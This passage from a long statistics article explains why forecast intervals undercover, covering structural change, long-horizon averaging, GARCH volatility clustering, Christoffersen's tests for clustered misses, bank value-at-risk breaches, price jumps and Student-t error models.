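Intervals can also be too narrow because of structural change, in which the process itself changes after the forecaster has fitted the model. One of Gardner's quarterly series changed trend drastically after the 56 quarters used for fitting, and only three of the next eight values fell inside the normal 95% intervals. Chatfield cites the sudden changes in many economic variables after the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war. Estimating the model more carefully from earlier data would not have shown when such a change was coming.

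The wholesaler avoids some of these problems by calculating the standard deviation from real forecast errors instead of from the fit of a model. Those errors already reflect past mistakes in the parameters and the choice of model. But they apply only to forecasts one month ahead, and the twelve months they cover may not include a structural change.

Chatfield reports that Granger suggested a different remedy, publishing 50% intervals, because outliers and wrong assumptions affect them less. The first table gives some reason to doubt this. With the right standard deviation and ν = 5, the 50% interval covers 7.6 points too much, while the 95% interval is off by only 0.3 points. The 50% interval would have the correct coverage if the true standard deviation were 20% larger than the estimate, but only because the error in the standard deviation would cancel the error from assuming the wrong distribution.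 Chatfield himself objects that an interval with only an even chance of containing the outcome is not very desirable.

### Does averaging over time thin the tails?

Pension funds and insurers often need to forecast an average over many years, and averaging can bring fat-tailed errors closer to the normal distribution. If the errors are independent and have a finite variance σ², the average of m errors has a standard deviation of σ/√m, and its distribution approaches the normal as m grows, by the central limit theorem. For Student t errors with ν = 5, the excess kurtosis is 6 for a single error and 6/12, or 0.5, for the average of twelve. The average also approaches the normal when the errors are dependent, as long as the dependence fades quickly.

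The far tail can thin much more slowly, because one huge error can dominate the whole sum. For the average to lie more than k of its own standard deviations from the mean, a single error has to exceed about k√m of the original ones, and any of the m errors could be the one that does. With tail index α and a large k, this gives

P(average beyond k of its sigmas) ≈ m × P(one error beyond k√m sigma) ≈ m^(1 − α/2) × P(one error beyond k sigma)

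Averaging over 100 periods divides the probability of an extreme outcome by about 1,000 if the tail exponent α is 5, but by only 10 if α is 3. The benefit disappears as α approaches 2. Below 2, the variance is infinite, the usual central limit theorem fails, and the spread of an average over m periods shrinks like m^(1/α − 1), more slowly than 1/√m.

Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, simulated a case of this last kind. Each simulated series had 260 observations, from which they computed a 90% interval for the average of the next 20 to 130 values. They ran 10,000 trials for each scenario. In the main comparison, each value was 0.6 times the previous one plus new noise. The light-tailed noise was a mixture of two normal distributions, and the heavy-tailed noise had a tail index of 1.5.

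They tested two methods. The normal approximation estimates a long-run standard deviation, which allows for dependence between nearby values. It then divides this by √m and multiplies by the normal quantile. The quantile method averages every run of m consecutive past values and takes the interval's limits from the quantiles of those averages.

| Method and noise | 20 periods | 60 periods | 130 periods |
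|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, light tails | 85.1% | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Normal approximation, heavy tails | 83.4% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Quantile method, light tails | 85.3% | 72.9% | 48.0% |
| Quantile method, heavy tails | 84.4% | 70.1% | 44.5% |

Heavy tails reduce the normal approximation's coverage by less than 2 percentage points over 20 periods but by 12 over 130. Most of the difference arises because the true spread shrinks more slowly than the method assumes. Between 20 and 130 periods, the method divides the interval's width by √6.5, or 2.55, but with a tail index of 1.5 the true spread shrinks only by a factor of 6.5^(1/3), or 1.87. The interval should therefore become about 27% narrower relative to the true spread. In the simulations, the typical relative width fell by 29%, from 0.80 to 0.57.

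Over 130 periods, heavy tails reduced the quantile method's coverage by only 3.5 points, but the method covered less than half of the outcomes even with light tails. A record of 260 observations contains just two separate stretches of 130, far too few to show how much averages over 130 periods vary.

With heavy-tailed noise, using a Student-t quantile instead of a normal one raised the normal approximation's coverage over 130 periods only from 64.3% to 64.4%. Long memory, where the influence of past noise fades very slowly, did more harm than heavy tails, cutting the method's coverage over 130 periods to 50% even with light-tailed noise. As in the first table, heavy tails raised the normal approximation's coverage in the simulations, from 61.5% to 64.5% for nominal 67% intervals over 20 periods.

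A tail index of 1.5 is a severe test. Fits to daily stock returns usually give 3 or more, so averaging should help more with such data than it did in these simulations.

Tests on real data also show coverage getting worse at very long horizons. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 annual series, most of them about 150 years long, covering variables such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates. They started with 48 years of data, constructed 68% forecast intervals for averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, and repeated the process one year at a time.

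For variables that tend to return to a stable average, such as economic growth, a simple model that predicts each value from the previous one did reasonably well. Half of its coverage rates lay between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For interest rates and other very persistent variables, a random walk did better. None of the six models had reliable coverage at 50 years. Fat tails probably don't explain why 68% intervals are too narrow, since they make these intervals too wide when the standard deviation is right. Persistence, structural change and the shortage of separate 50-year periods are more likely causes.

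### Newer forecasting models

Undercoverage is smaller in some recent models. In M4, a later competition in the Makridakis series, entrants could submit 95% intervals as well as single-number forecasts. As Lunsford and West note, M4 used a scaled version of the Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is the width plus 40 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside the interval. Unlike coverage, the score therefore depends on the size of a miss. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) reports that the second-placed team built its intervals by averaging the 95% limits of three simple methods with equal weights, ignoring the characteristics of each series.

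More recently, developers have trained time series foundation models on large collections of series, so that the models can forecast new series without retraining. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five of them against two older methods. The foundation models were consistently better calibrated (their stated probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies), and they tended to be neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. *$t_0$* (2026) reports similar results for a newer model. Two of that model's intervals contained 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points fewer outcomes than they should have, a small shortfall next to the 17 points in Gardner's test. At each of the eleven quantiles, the share of outcomes below the forecast was within 1.4 points of the intended share.

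These are averages over many forecasts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the assessment of a model can depend on the horizon and on how researchers combine the results. *$t_0$* gives the extreme example of a model that ignores recent data and always forecasts the long-run distribution of the series. This model is well calibrated on average, but its forecasts contain no information about what is coming. If the spread of the errors changes over time, its intervals will be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones.

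## Why do intervals fail together in a crisis?

Intervals fail together when the spread of the errors rises and the intervals stay as wide as before. Suppose a forecaster's errors are normal in every period, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in crises, and 5% of periods are crises. The variance of all the errors together is 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 3² = 1.40, which makes the pooled standard deviation 1.18. The fourth power of a normal error averages 3σ⁴, so

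kurtosis = 3 × (0.95 × 1⁴ + 0.05 × 3⁴) ÷ 1.40² = 15 ÷ 1.96 = 7.65

The pooled errors have fat tails, although the errors within each state, calm or crisis, do not. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 pooled standard deviations, or 1.96 × 1.18 = 2.32, on each side of the forecast. That distance is 2.32 standard deviations of the calm-period errors and covers 98% of calm outcomes, but it is only 0.77 standard deviations of the crisis errors and covers 56% of crisis outcomes. Overall coverage is 96%, yet more than half of all misses fall in the 5% of periods that are crises.

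A fat-tailed distribution with a fixed spread does not solve the problem. The table includes an interval based on a Student-t distribution with 5.3 degrees of freedom, which has the same kurtosis as the pooled errors.

| 95% interval | Reach on each side | Overall coverage | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, pooled standard deviation | 2.32 | 96% | 98% | 56% |
| Student-t, same standard deviation and kurtosis | 2.36 | 96% | 98% | 57% |
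| Exact quantiles of the pooled errors | 2.19 | 95% | 97% | 54% |
| Separate interval for each state | 1.96 or 5.88 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Using the exact quantiles corrects the overall coverage but makes the crisis coverage slightly worse, because the normal interval was a little too wide on average. At the 99% level, the exact interval reaches 3.86 on each side but still misses one crisis outcome in five, and 99% of its misses occur in crises. Separate intervals for the two states do much better, and their mean reach is 2.16, slightly less than the exact fixed interval's 2.19.

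The forecaster can use separate intervals only with some sign of which state comes next. If crises struck at random, the fixed interval's conditional coverage would be correct, because nothing known beforehand would help predict them. In practice, crises tend to last. If they last ten periods on average, the chance that the normal interval misses is 22% in the period after a miss, compared with 3.4% after a period without one.

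A shared crisis also makes many intervals fail at once. Suppose the wholesaler forecasts twenty products, and all of them enter the crisis state together. In a crisis period, about nine of the twenty intervals will miss. If misses were independent and occurred at their average rate, nine or more intervals would miss in about one period in 25 million. With the shared crisis, nine or more miss in about 3% of all periods.

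### Volatility clustering and GARCH

In financial data, large errors tend to follow large errors, of either sign, and small errors follow small ones. This is volatility clustering, and it gives forecasters the sign they need. The most common model of it is GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which the economist Tim Bollerslev published in 1986 as an extension of Robert Engle's ARCH model. Its simplest version, GARCH(1,1), updates the variance forecast each day from the latest error e and the latest variance forecast σ²:

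next variance = ω + α × e² + β × σ²

The forecaster estimates the constants ω, α and β from past data. (This α is a weight, unrelated to the tail index.) Each error is the day's standard deviation times a random shock z, which is standard normal in the basic model. If α + β is below 1, the variance has a long-run average of ω/(1 − α − β).

With α = 0.10, β = 0.88 and ω = 0.02, the long-run variance is 1. The next table shows how the model responds to a sudden error of −4 when the variance starts at that level.

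| Day | Variance forecast | 95% interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | ±3.10 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 2.62 | ±3.17 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.35 | ±3.01 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 2.19 | ±2.90 | |

The variance for day 2 is 0.02 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.88 × 1 = 2.50. The interval widens enough to contain the error of +2.0, which a fixed interval of ±1.96 would have missed. On average, the gap between the variance and its long-run level shrinks by a factor of α + β, or 0.98, each day, so half of the extra variance remains about 34 days after the shock.

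GARCH could not prevent the first error. After a long quiet period, its variance forecast is below the long-run average, so the interval is at its narrowest if a crisis begins then. The basic model also squares the error, which discards its direction. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who chairs the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, notes in the slides *Endogenous Price Jumps & Quadratic Hawkes Processes* that falling prices tend to raise future volatility. Price trends in either direction also raise it.

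Even with normal shocks, GARCH produces fat tails. To find the kurtosis, set the long-run variance to 1, square both sides of the recursion and take averages. Since z² averages 1 and z⁴ averages 3, the average of σ⁴ satisfies

avg σ⁴ = (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) + (p² + 2α²) × avg σ⁴, with p = α + β

The kurtosis of the errors is three times this average, which gives

kurtosis = 3 × (1 − p²) ÷ (1 − p² − 2α²)

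For α = 0.10 and β = 0.88, p² is 0.9604 and the kurtosis is 3 × 0.0396 ÷ 0.0196, or 6.06. The kurtosis is very sensitive to α. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.83, α + β is still 0.98, but the denominator is negative, so the kurtosis is infinite. The tail of a GARCH process also follows a power law. Its index is the value of k for which the average of (αz² + β)^(k/2) equals 1, which is about 5.6 in the first case.

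### Fat tails that remain after GARCH

A forecaster can check how much of the fat tail comes from changing volatility by dividing each error by the standard deviation forecast for that day, which gives the standardized residuals. In the two-state example, dividing by 1 in calm periods and 3 in crises reduces the kurtosis from 7.65 to exactly 3. If the errors were independent draws from a Student-t distribution with a fixed spread, dividing by that spread would leave the kurtosis unchanged. A histogram of the raw errors could look much the same in both cases.

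Financial data usually show both. Mittnik and Paolella (2003), in *Prediction of Financial Downside-Risk with Heavy-Tailed Conditional Distributions*, write that residuals from GARCH models of financial returns often still have considerable excess kurtosis. They fitted GARCH-type models with Student-t shocks to the daily exchange rates of five currencies against the US dollar, from January 1980 to July 1994. The estimated degrees of freedom, ν, ranged from 5.5 for the Japanese yen to 8.3 for the Swiss franc. By the formula 6/(ν − 4), the shocks alone have an excess kurtosis of about 4.0 for the yen and 1.4 for the franc.

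When volatility changes, the interval has to widen and narrow with it. The fat tails that remain after this adjustment also require a multiplier larger than 1.96 or 2.58, in both calm and turbulent periods. A forecaster who corrects only the multiplier will still see misses come in clusters.

### Testing whether misses cluster

In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most researchers tested only whether intervals had the right overall rate of misses, and implicitly assumed that the error variance was constant even when it clearly was not. If an interval has the right conditional coverage, the chance of a miss is the same in every period, whatever happened before, and two separate tests check for this.

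Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Let q be the promised miss rate, n₁ the number of misses, n₀ the number of hits and q̂ the observed miss rate, n₁/(n₀ + n₁). The test of the overall rate compares how probable the record is under q and under q̂:

LR(rate) = −2 × ln [ (1 − q)^n₀ × q^n₁ ÷ ((1 − q̂)^n₀ × q̂^n₁) ]

If the promised rate is right and the record is long, this number exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

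The test of independence looks at pairs of neighboring periods. Let n₀₁ be the number of hits followed by a miss, n₁₁ the number of misses followed by another miss, and so on. The miss rate after a hit is q₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁), the rate after a miss is q₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁), and q₁ is the rate over all pairs. Then

LR(independence) = −2 × ln [ (1 − q₁)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) × q₁^(n₀₁ + n₁₁) ÷ ((1 − q₀₁)^n₀₀ × q₀₁^n₀₁ × (1 − q₁₁)^n₁₀ × q₁₁^n₁₁) ]

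The threshold is again 3.84. Take a record of forty 90% intervals with four misses close together:

00000000000000000000 11011 000000000000000

Four misses in forty is exactly 10%, so LR(rate) is zero and the intervals pass the first test. The record has 39 neighboring pairs.

| | Followed by a hit | Followed by a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 33 | 2 | 5.7% |
| After a miss | 2 | 2 | 50% |
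| All pairs | 35 | 4 | 10.3% |

The log probability of the pairs is −12.90 with a single miss rate of 10.3% and −10.44 with the two separate rates. LR(independence) is twice the difference, or 4.92, so the test rejects independence. If the four misses had been scattered through the middle of the record, LR(independence) would have been 0.92.

Christoffersen's joint test of conditional coverage adds the two numbers and uses a threshold of 5.99, because it tests two conditions at once. The sum here is 4.92, so the joint test does not reject these intervals. Forty forecasts are too few to give much confidence in any of the three results.

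The independence test can also fail to detect clusters in which misses are close together but not consecutive. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) therefore add a test by Christoffersen and Pelletier that uses the waiting times between misses. If misses are independent, the chance of a new one does not depend on how long ago the last one happened.

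### Banks' value-at-risk breaches

Large banks publish some of the best records of interval failures. Each day they calculate a value at risk (VaR), the loss that their trading positions should exceed on only 1% of days. VaR is the limit of a one-sided 99% forecast interval, and a day with a larger loss is called a breach, or backtesting exception. A bank should expect two or three breaches a year.

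O'Brien and Szerszen studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, which they date from June 2007. The table gives the share of days on which each bank's loss exceeded its VaR. They left the fifth bank out of their main results for the earlier period because its record was shorter.

| Bank | Before June 2007 | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% |
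| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | not given | 2.7% |

Over the whole period, the breach rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, so someone who tested only the overall rate would have approved their models. The independence tests rejected all five banks' models because almost every breach fell in the crisis. Breach rates before the crisis were low partly because the banks counted fees and interest as trading income, which offset some losses, and partly because their VaRs were too cautious.

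The banks' intervals then widened too slowly. Most of the five calculated VaR from the past one to five years of market price movements, and they updated those histories with an average lag of about a month. O'Brien and Szerszen also fitted GARCH models to each bank's daily trading results. These models also had too many breaches in the crisis, but fewer than the banks' own models, and the breaches showed little clustering. The improvement was large for the two worst banks and slight for the other three. However, GARCH overreacted to very large one-day losses.

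The Swiss bank UBS had an even more extreme record. *var exceptions reflect volatile season* reported in autumn 2007 that UBS had announced 16 breaches, its first since 1998. UBS then had 50 in 2008, about twenty times the expected number.

In the first quarter of 2020, when COVID-19 reached the United States and Europe, nine of the largest banks operating in the US had 57 VaR breaches, an average of 6.3 each. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, found that most came in March. A correct 99% VaR would have produced about 0.6 breaches per bank. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* lists eight for Wells Fargo, seven each for JP Morgan and Bank of America, and none for BNY Mellon.

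Under US rules, more breaches mean higher capital requirements. Regulators stopped an increase of about $3.3 billion and later excluded all breaches between March 6 and March 27. They argued that unusual markets, not poor models, had caused the breaches. To test this claim, Abboud and colleagues applied several standard models to a simple portfolio of equal parts stocks, US government bonds and corporate bonds.

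| Model | Breaches, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, daily data but constants from 2019 | 9 |
| Past year's returns, no model of volatility | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week old and constants from 2019 | 11 |

The banks did about as well as the best of these. This is good evidence that their models were no worse than the alternatives, but even the best GARCH model had very poor coverage. If breaches were independent and had a 1% chance each day, six or more in a quarter would happen about once in 26,000 quarters. GARCH reacted to the crisis, but not enough. Its estimated α rose from 0.29 on March 6 to 0.39 on March 28, so the earlier value gave too little weight to the latest shocks. By the formula above, the kurtosis of the process went from about 9.6 to infinity, although estimates from 261 days of data are rough.

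Banks also had some warning that they did not use. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) reports that breaches in the previous ten business days helped predict further ones, and that this effect grew during the crisis. The level of the VIX, an index of the stock market volatility implied by option prices, also helped predict breaches. A VaR with correct conditional coverage would already have accounted for both.

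The trade publication Risk.net has tracked breaches at a wider group of US banks. *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* is the source of the figures for 2025 and early 2020, and *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* is the source of the others.

| Period | Breaches per quarter |
|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 207 |
| Q2 2020 to Q3 2021 | 7 or fewer |
| Q4 2021 to Q1 2023 | 10 to 30 |
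| Q2 2023 to Q3 2024 | under 10 |
| Q4 2024 | 15 |
| Q2 2025 | 34 |

The group has about three dozen banks, so a correct 99% VaR would produce roughly 22 breaches a quarter, or about 450 over the five years from 2020 to 2024. The actual total was between 280 and 500. The average rate was therefore acceptable or even low, but at least two-fifths of the breaches came in a single quarter. This is close to the two-state example, with too few breaches in most quarters and far too many in one.

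The 34 breaches in the second quarter of 2025 followed President Trump's announcement of new tariffs on April 2. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports two breaches each at Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan, in a quarter when US banks earned record trading revenues. BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank also had two each in April, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. These banks hold different positions and use different models, but the same announcement affected all of them.

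Goldman Sachs had three VAR breaches in the first quarter of 2026, and its capital multiplier rose above the minimum for the first time in more than a decade (Walker, 2026, *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*). In the third quarter, breaches at US banks more than doubled (Buttle, 2026, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*).

### Why prices jump

GARCH describes what happens after a large move but does not explain the move itself. Some jumps, such as the one after the tariff announcement, fit the traditional explanation that prices move sharply because investors learn something important, but many do not. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) found in *What Moves Stock Prices?* that large market moves often occurred on days without identifiable major news, and that the market reacted rather little to many major political and world events.

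Far more precise matching of news and prices has not solved the puzzle. *So Many Jumps, So Few News* compares jumps in individual US stock prices with a database of machine-readable news about companies, industries and the economy. Most of the relevant news quickly led to a jump, as the traditional explanation predicts, but the vast majority of jumps had no public news to explain them. Some of these may still have had an outside cause, such as private information or news missing from the database.

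Bouchaud (2026), in *Why do prices jump?*, concludes that after years of research "we still aren't sure". One-minute price moves of more than four standard deviations occur about once in 800 observations, or about every two days for a US stock, which trades for 390 minutes a day. Under a normal distribution, they would occur once in 16,000 observations, or about every 41 days. Many of these moves occur without news, and Bouchaud suggests that markets may produce some of them through liquidity crises. In such a crisis, a modest price move leads traders to withdraw their offers to buy or sell. The next order then moves the price further, and more traders withdraw. The forced selling that Khandani and Lo proposed as an explanation for August 2007 is a similar but slower process.

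Some statistical evidence supports dividing price jumps into two kinds. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) reports that jumps caused by news and jumps that arise within the market differ, on average, in the surrounding volatility and the preceding price trend. It concludes that small, seemingly unimportant fluctuations can set off a cascade that ends in a large jump.

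News may explain more of the jumps that affect a whole market. He (2026) matches market-wide jumps at any hour with news reports from the same time that identify a cause, so the analysis also captures news that breaks while stock exchanges are closed. These reports are weaker evidence than news that came before the jump, though, because journalists usually look for a reason after a large move.

Part of the disagreement may come from how often researchers measure prices. Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2026), in *Fact or friction*, used prices recorded to the millisecond and found that true jumps were rare and accounted for very little of the total variation. Many apparent jumps in less frequent data were short bursts of volatility, in which the price moved through many small steps. The distinction hardly matters for day-ahead forecasts, since either a jump or a burst produces one large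 error.

Knowing the cause of a jump can still help with the next forecast. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues studied next-day newspaper accounts of 6,200 large daily moves in 16 national stock markets. Volatility was lower after moves with a clear cause, and much lower after those caused by monetary policy, even when they controlled for earlier volatility. A basic GARCH model uses only the size of the error, so it widens the next day's interval by the same amount after a move caused by a central bank announcement as after an equally large unexplained one.

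## What changes when errors are modelled with a Student-t distribution?

Modelling errors with a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one makes the outer forecast intervals wider for a given standard deviation. It also gives large past errors less influence when the forecaster estimates the model, which can make the intervals narrower. A Student-t interval is therefore not always wider than a normal one.

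For errors with a standard deviation of 2, the table compares how far the intervals reach on each side of the forecast under a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with ν = 5.

| Nominal coverage | Normal | Student-t, ν = 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.13 | −17% |
| 80% | 2.56 | 2.29 | −11% |
| 90% | 3.29 | 3.12 | −5% |
| 95% | 3.92 | 3.98 | +2% |
| 99% | 5.15 | 6.25 | +21% |
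| 99.9% | 6.58 | 10.64 | +62% |

### Scale and standard deviation

To get the 99% figure, the forecaster first converts the standard deviation σ into the Student-t scale s:

s = σ × √((ν − 2)/ν) = 2 × √(3/5) = 1.55

The standard Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has 0.5% of its probability above 4.03, so the interval extends 4.03 × 1.55 = 6.25 on each side.

A common mistake is to multiply the Student-t quantile by the standard deviation instead of the scale parameter. For the 95% interval, this gives a half-width of 2.57 × 2 = 5.14 instead of 3.98, so the interval is 29% too wide and covers 97.9% of outcomes. With ν = 3, the same mistake makes the interval 73% too wide.

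The mistake may come from introductory statistics, where the Student-t distribution has another use. A forecaster who estimates the standard deviation of normal errors from n observations is right to multiply that estimate directly by a Student-t quantile with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Those degrees of freedom reflect the amount of data, not the fatness of the error distribution's tails, and the correction shrinks as n grows.

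Published models also differ in how they scale the Student-t distribution. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) rescales it so that its variance is 1 for every ν above 2. The lecture notes *The QGARCH(1,1) model* leave it unscaled, with a variance of ν/(ν − 2), as do Mittnik and Paolella in their exchange-rate models. A "volatility" of 2 is therefore the standard deviation in a rescaled model but the scale parameter in an unscaled one, where the standard deviation at ν = 5 is about 2.58, or 29% higher.

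### Why large errors count for less

Forecasters usually estimate the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters under which the observed errors have the highest joint probability density. Write e for an error measured from the centre of the distribution. For n errors, the logarithm of the Student-t likelihood is

log L = constant − n × ln s − ((ν + 1)/2) × Σ ln(1 + e²/(νs²))

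where the constant depends only on ν. Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Student's T*, give the derivatives for a regression. For a single centre, setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ (ν + 1) × e/(νs² + e²) = 0

and multiplying by s² turns this into

Σ w × e = 0, with w = (ν + 1)/(ν + e²/s²)

The best centre is therefore an average of the observations, each weighted by its w. Under the normal distribution every weight is 1. Similarly, setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that s² equals the average of w × e².

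| Size of error, in scale units | Weight, ν = 5 | Weight, ν = 30 | Pull on the centre, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The last column is the weight times the error. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 pulls the centre ten times as hard as an error of 1. With ν = 5, the pull grows only until the error reaches √5, or 2.24, scale units and then declines, so an error of 10 pulls less than an error of 1. The larger error still affects the estimated scale, but its contribution, the weighted square w × e²/s², cannot exceed ν + 1, which is 6 here. Without the weight, it would contribute 100.

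The weights depend on the centre and scale, which in turn depend on the weights, so the software alternates between estimating the weights and estimating the centre and scale until the values stop changing. With ν fixed at 5, October in the wholesaler's dock-strike year ends up 5.0 scale units from the centre and gets a weight of 0.20.

| Fit to the year with the strike | Normal | Student-t, ν = 5 |
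|---|---|---|
| Centre of the errors | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| Standard deviation | 3.76 | 3.01 |
| Reach of the 95% interval | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Reach of the 99% interval | 9.7 | 9.4 |

Because of one strike, the normal fit would shift every future forecast down by one unit, while the Student-t fit would shift each one down by a quarter of a unit. The Student-t intervals are also narrower, even at 99%, because the lower standard deviation more than offsets the larger multiplier.

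### A separate variance for each period

The weights have a natural interpretation if each period draws its own variance, as in the mixture used earlier to derive the Student-t distribution. *Reference Bayesian analysis for hierarchical models* (2019) writes this mixture in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. With a scale of 1, each period's precision comes from a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to ν/2.

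Once the forecaster has seen an error y, the precision still follows a gamma distribution, but the parameters are now (ν + 1)/2 and (ν + y²)/2. The mean of a gamma distribution is the first parameter divided by the second, so the expected precision is

(ν + 1)/(ν + y²)

This is exactly the weight w. A very large error probably came from a period with a large variance, and an observation from such a period provides little information about the centre.

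For errors with an overall standard deviation of 2 and ν = 5, half of all periods have a standard deviation below 1.66, and one in twenty has a standard deviation above 3.24. The basic model draws each period's standard deviation independently, so the Student-t distribution alone cannot reproduce volatility clustering.

### Estimating the degrees of freedom

The simplest approach is to estimate ν by maximum likelihood along with the centre and scale, but short records contain very little information about ν. The next table shows the wholesaler's fit repeated for six values of ν and compares each likelihood with the highest of the six, which occurs at ν = 2.

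| ν | Relative likelihood | Reach of the 95% interval | Reach of the 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 20.8 | 104 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Normal | 0.09 | 7.4 | 9.7 |

A standard 95% confidence interval for ν includes every value whose likelihood is at least about 15% of the maximum, which here means everything from 1 to 10. The choice of ν between 3 and 10 hardly affects the 95% forecast interval, but the 99% forecast interval is a third wider at ν = 3 than at ν = 10. All of the evidence for fat tails comes from one month.

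Longer records help less than one might hope. Ng and colleagues give the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks and can be used to approximate the standard error of the estimate.

| True ν | Standard error, 100 observations | Standard error, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

When the true ν is 5, a hundred monthly errors (more than eight years of data) are barely enough to distinguish ν = 3 from ν = 9. This is because Student-t distributions with moderate ν differ mainly in the far tail, where a sample has few observations or none.

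Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum at a finite ν at all. Fonseca, Cerqueira and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of degrees of freedom estimation in the Asymmetric GARCH model*, give a test for this. Let z be the residuals divided by their standard deviation under a normal fit. The likelihood is badly behaved if

Σ (z² − 1)² < 2n

Multiplying out the square shows that the sum equals n × (kurtosis − 1), so the condition is that the sample kurtosis is below 3. The wholesaler's year without the strike has a kurtosis of 1.91, which meets the condition, and the estimate of ν tends to infinity. The same happens with slightly more than half of normal samples, which is reasonable because the correct ν is then infinite. But it can also happen with short samples from fat-tailed distributions.

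In the same work, Fonseca and colleagues simulated series with changing volatility to test how often data identify the right model. They chose between normal and Student-t shocks using Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data.

| True shocks | Correct choice, 150 observations | Correct choice, 500 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86% | 100% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 89% | 99% |
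| Student-t, ν = 6 | 45% | 93% |

With ν = 6, close to many estimates for exchange rates, 150 observations were not enough to find the right model even half the time.

Estimation can also break down in the other direction. Cheng, Wang and Yang (2018), in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors*, point out that the likelihood can go to infinity as the scale goes to zero, if ν is small enough. To see why, suppose the model fits k of the n observations exactly. Each of these contributes a density proportional to 1/s, and each of the others contributes roughly s^ν when s is tiny. The product is about

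s^(ν(n − k) − k)

which grows without limit as s shrinks whenever ν is below k/(n − k). For twelve errors with one exact fit, the threshold is only 0.09. A regression with 60 coefficients can pass exactly through 60 of 100 points, and there it is 1.5. The R Documentation's *studentt* warns users about false solutions when ν is close to 1 or the scale is close to zero.

Estimates of ν can also be inaccurate when a model has many coefficients. In simulations by Ng and colleagues with 300 observations and a true ν of 2, the typical error in the estimated ν was about 0.34 with up to 20 coefficients and 1.68 with 80. Adjusting for uncertainty in the other parameters reduced the error with 80 coefficients to 0.91. With 100 observations and 60 coefficients, the software failed in two-thirds of runs. A model that flexible can fit the extreme observations too closely, which makes the residuals look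 less fat-tailed than the true errors.

One way to handle weak data is to fix ν in small samples and estimate it only in large ones, which is older advice that Ng and colleagues cite. Fixing ν works well for the centre of the distribution. In their simulation with 21 observations and a true ν of 2, fixing ν at 3 gave slightly better regression coefficients than fixing it at 2. Fixing ν is riskier for the outer intervals, as the wholesaler's figures show.

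A less rigid choice is to give ν a prior distribution, which describes how plausible its values are before seeing the data. *Bayesian Estimation of the Degrees of Freedom Parameter of the Student-t Distribution* (2021) tests exponential priors with means from 1 to 20. For a short record, means of 1 and 20 could lead to very different 99% intervals. *Penalising model component complexity* starts from the normal distribution and penalizes departures from it, because a forecaster using the usual priors would overfit normal data. Fonseca and colleagues object to exponential priors because the result mostly repeats the prior when the likelihood has no maximum. They recommend a Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from the Fisher information, so nobody has to choose its mean. But any prior has a lot of influence when the likelihood is flat, so a forecaster should check whether the 99% interval changes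 much under a different one.

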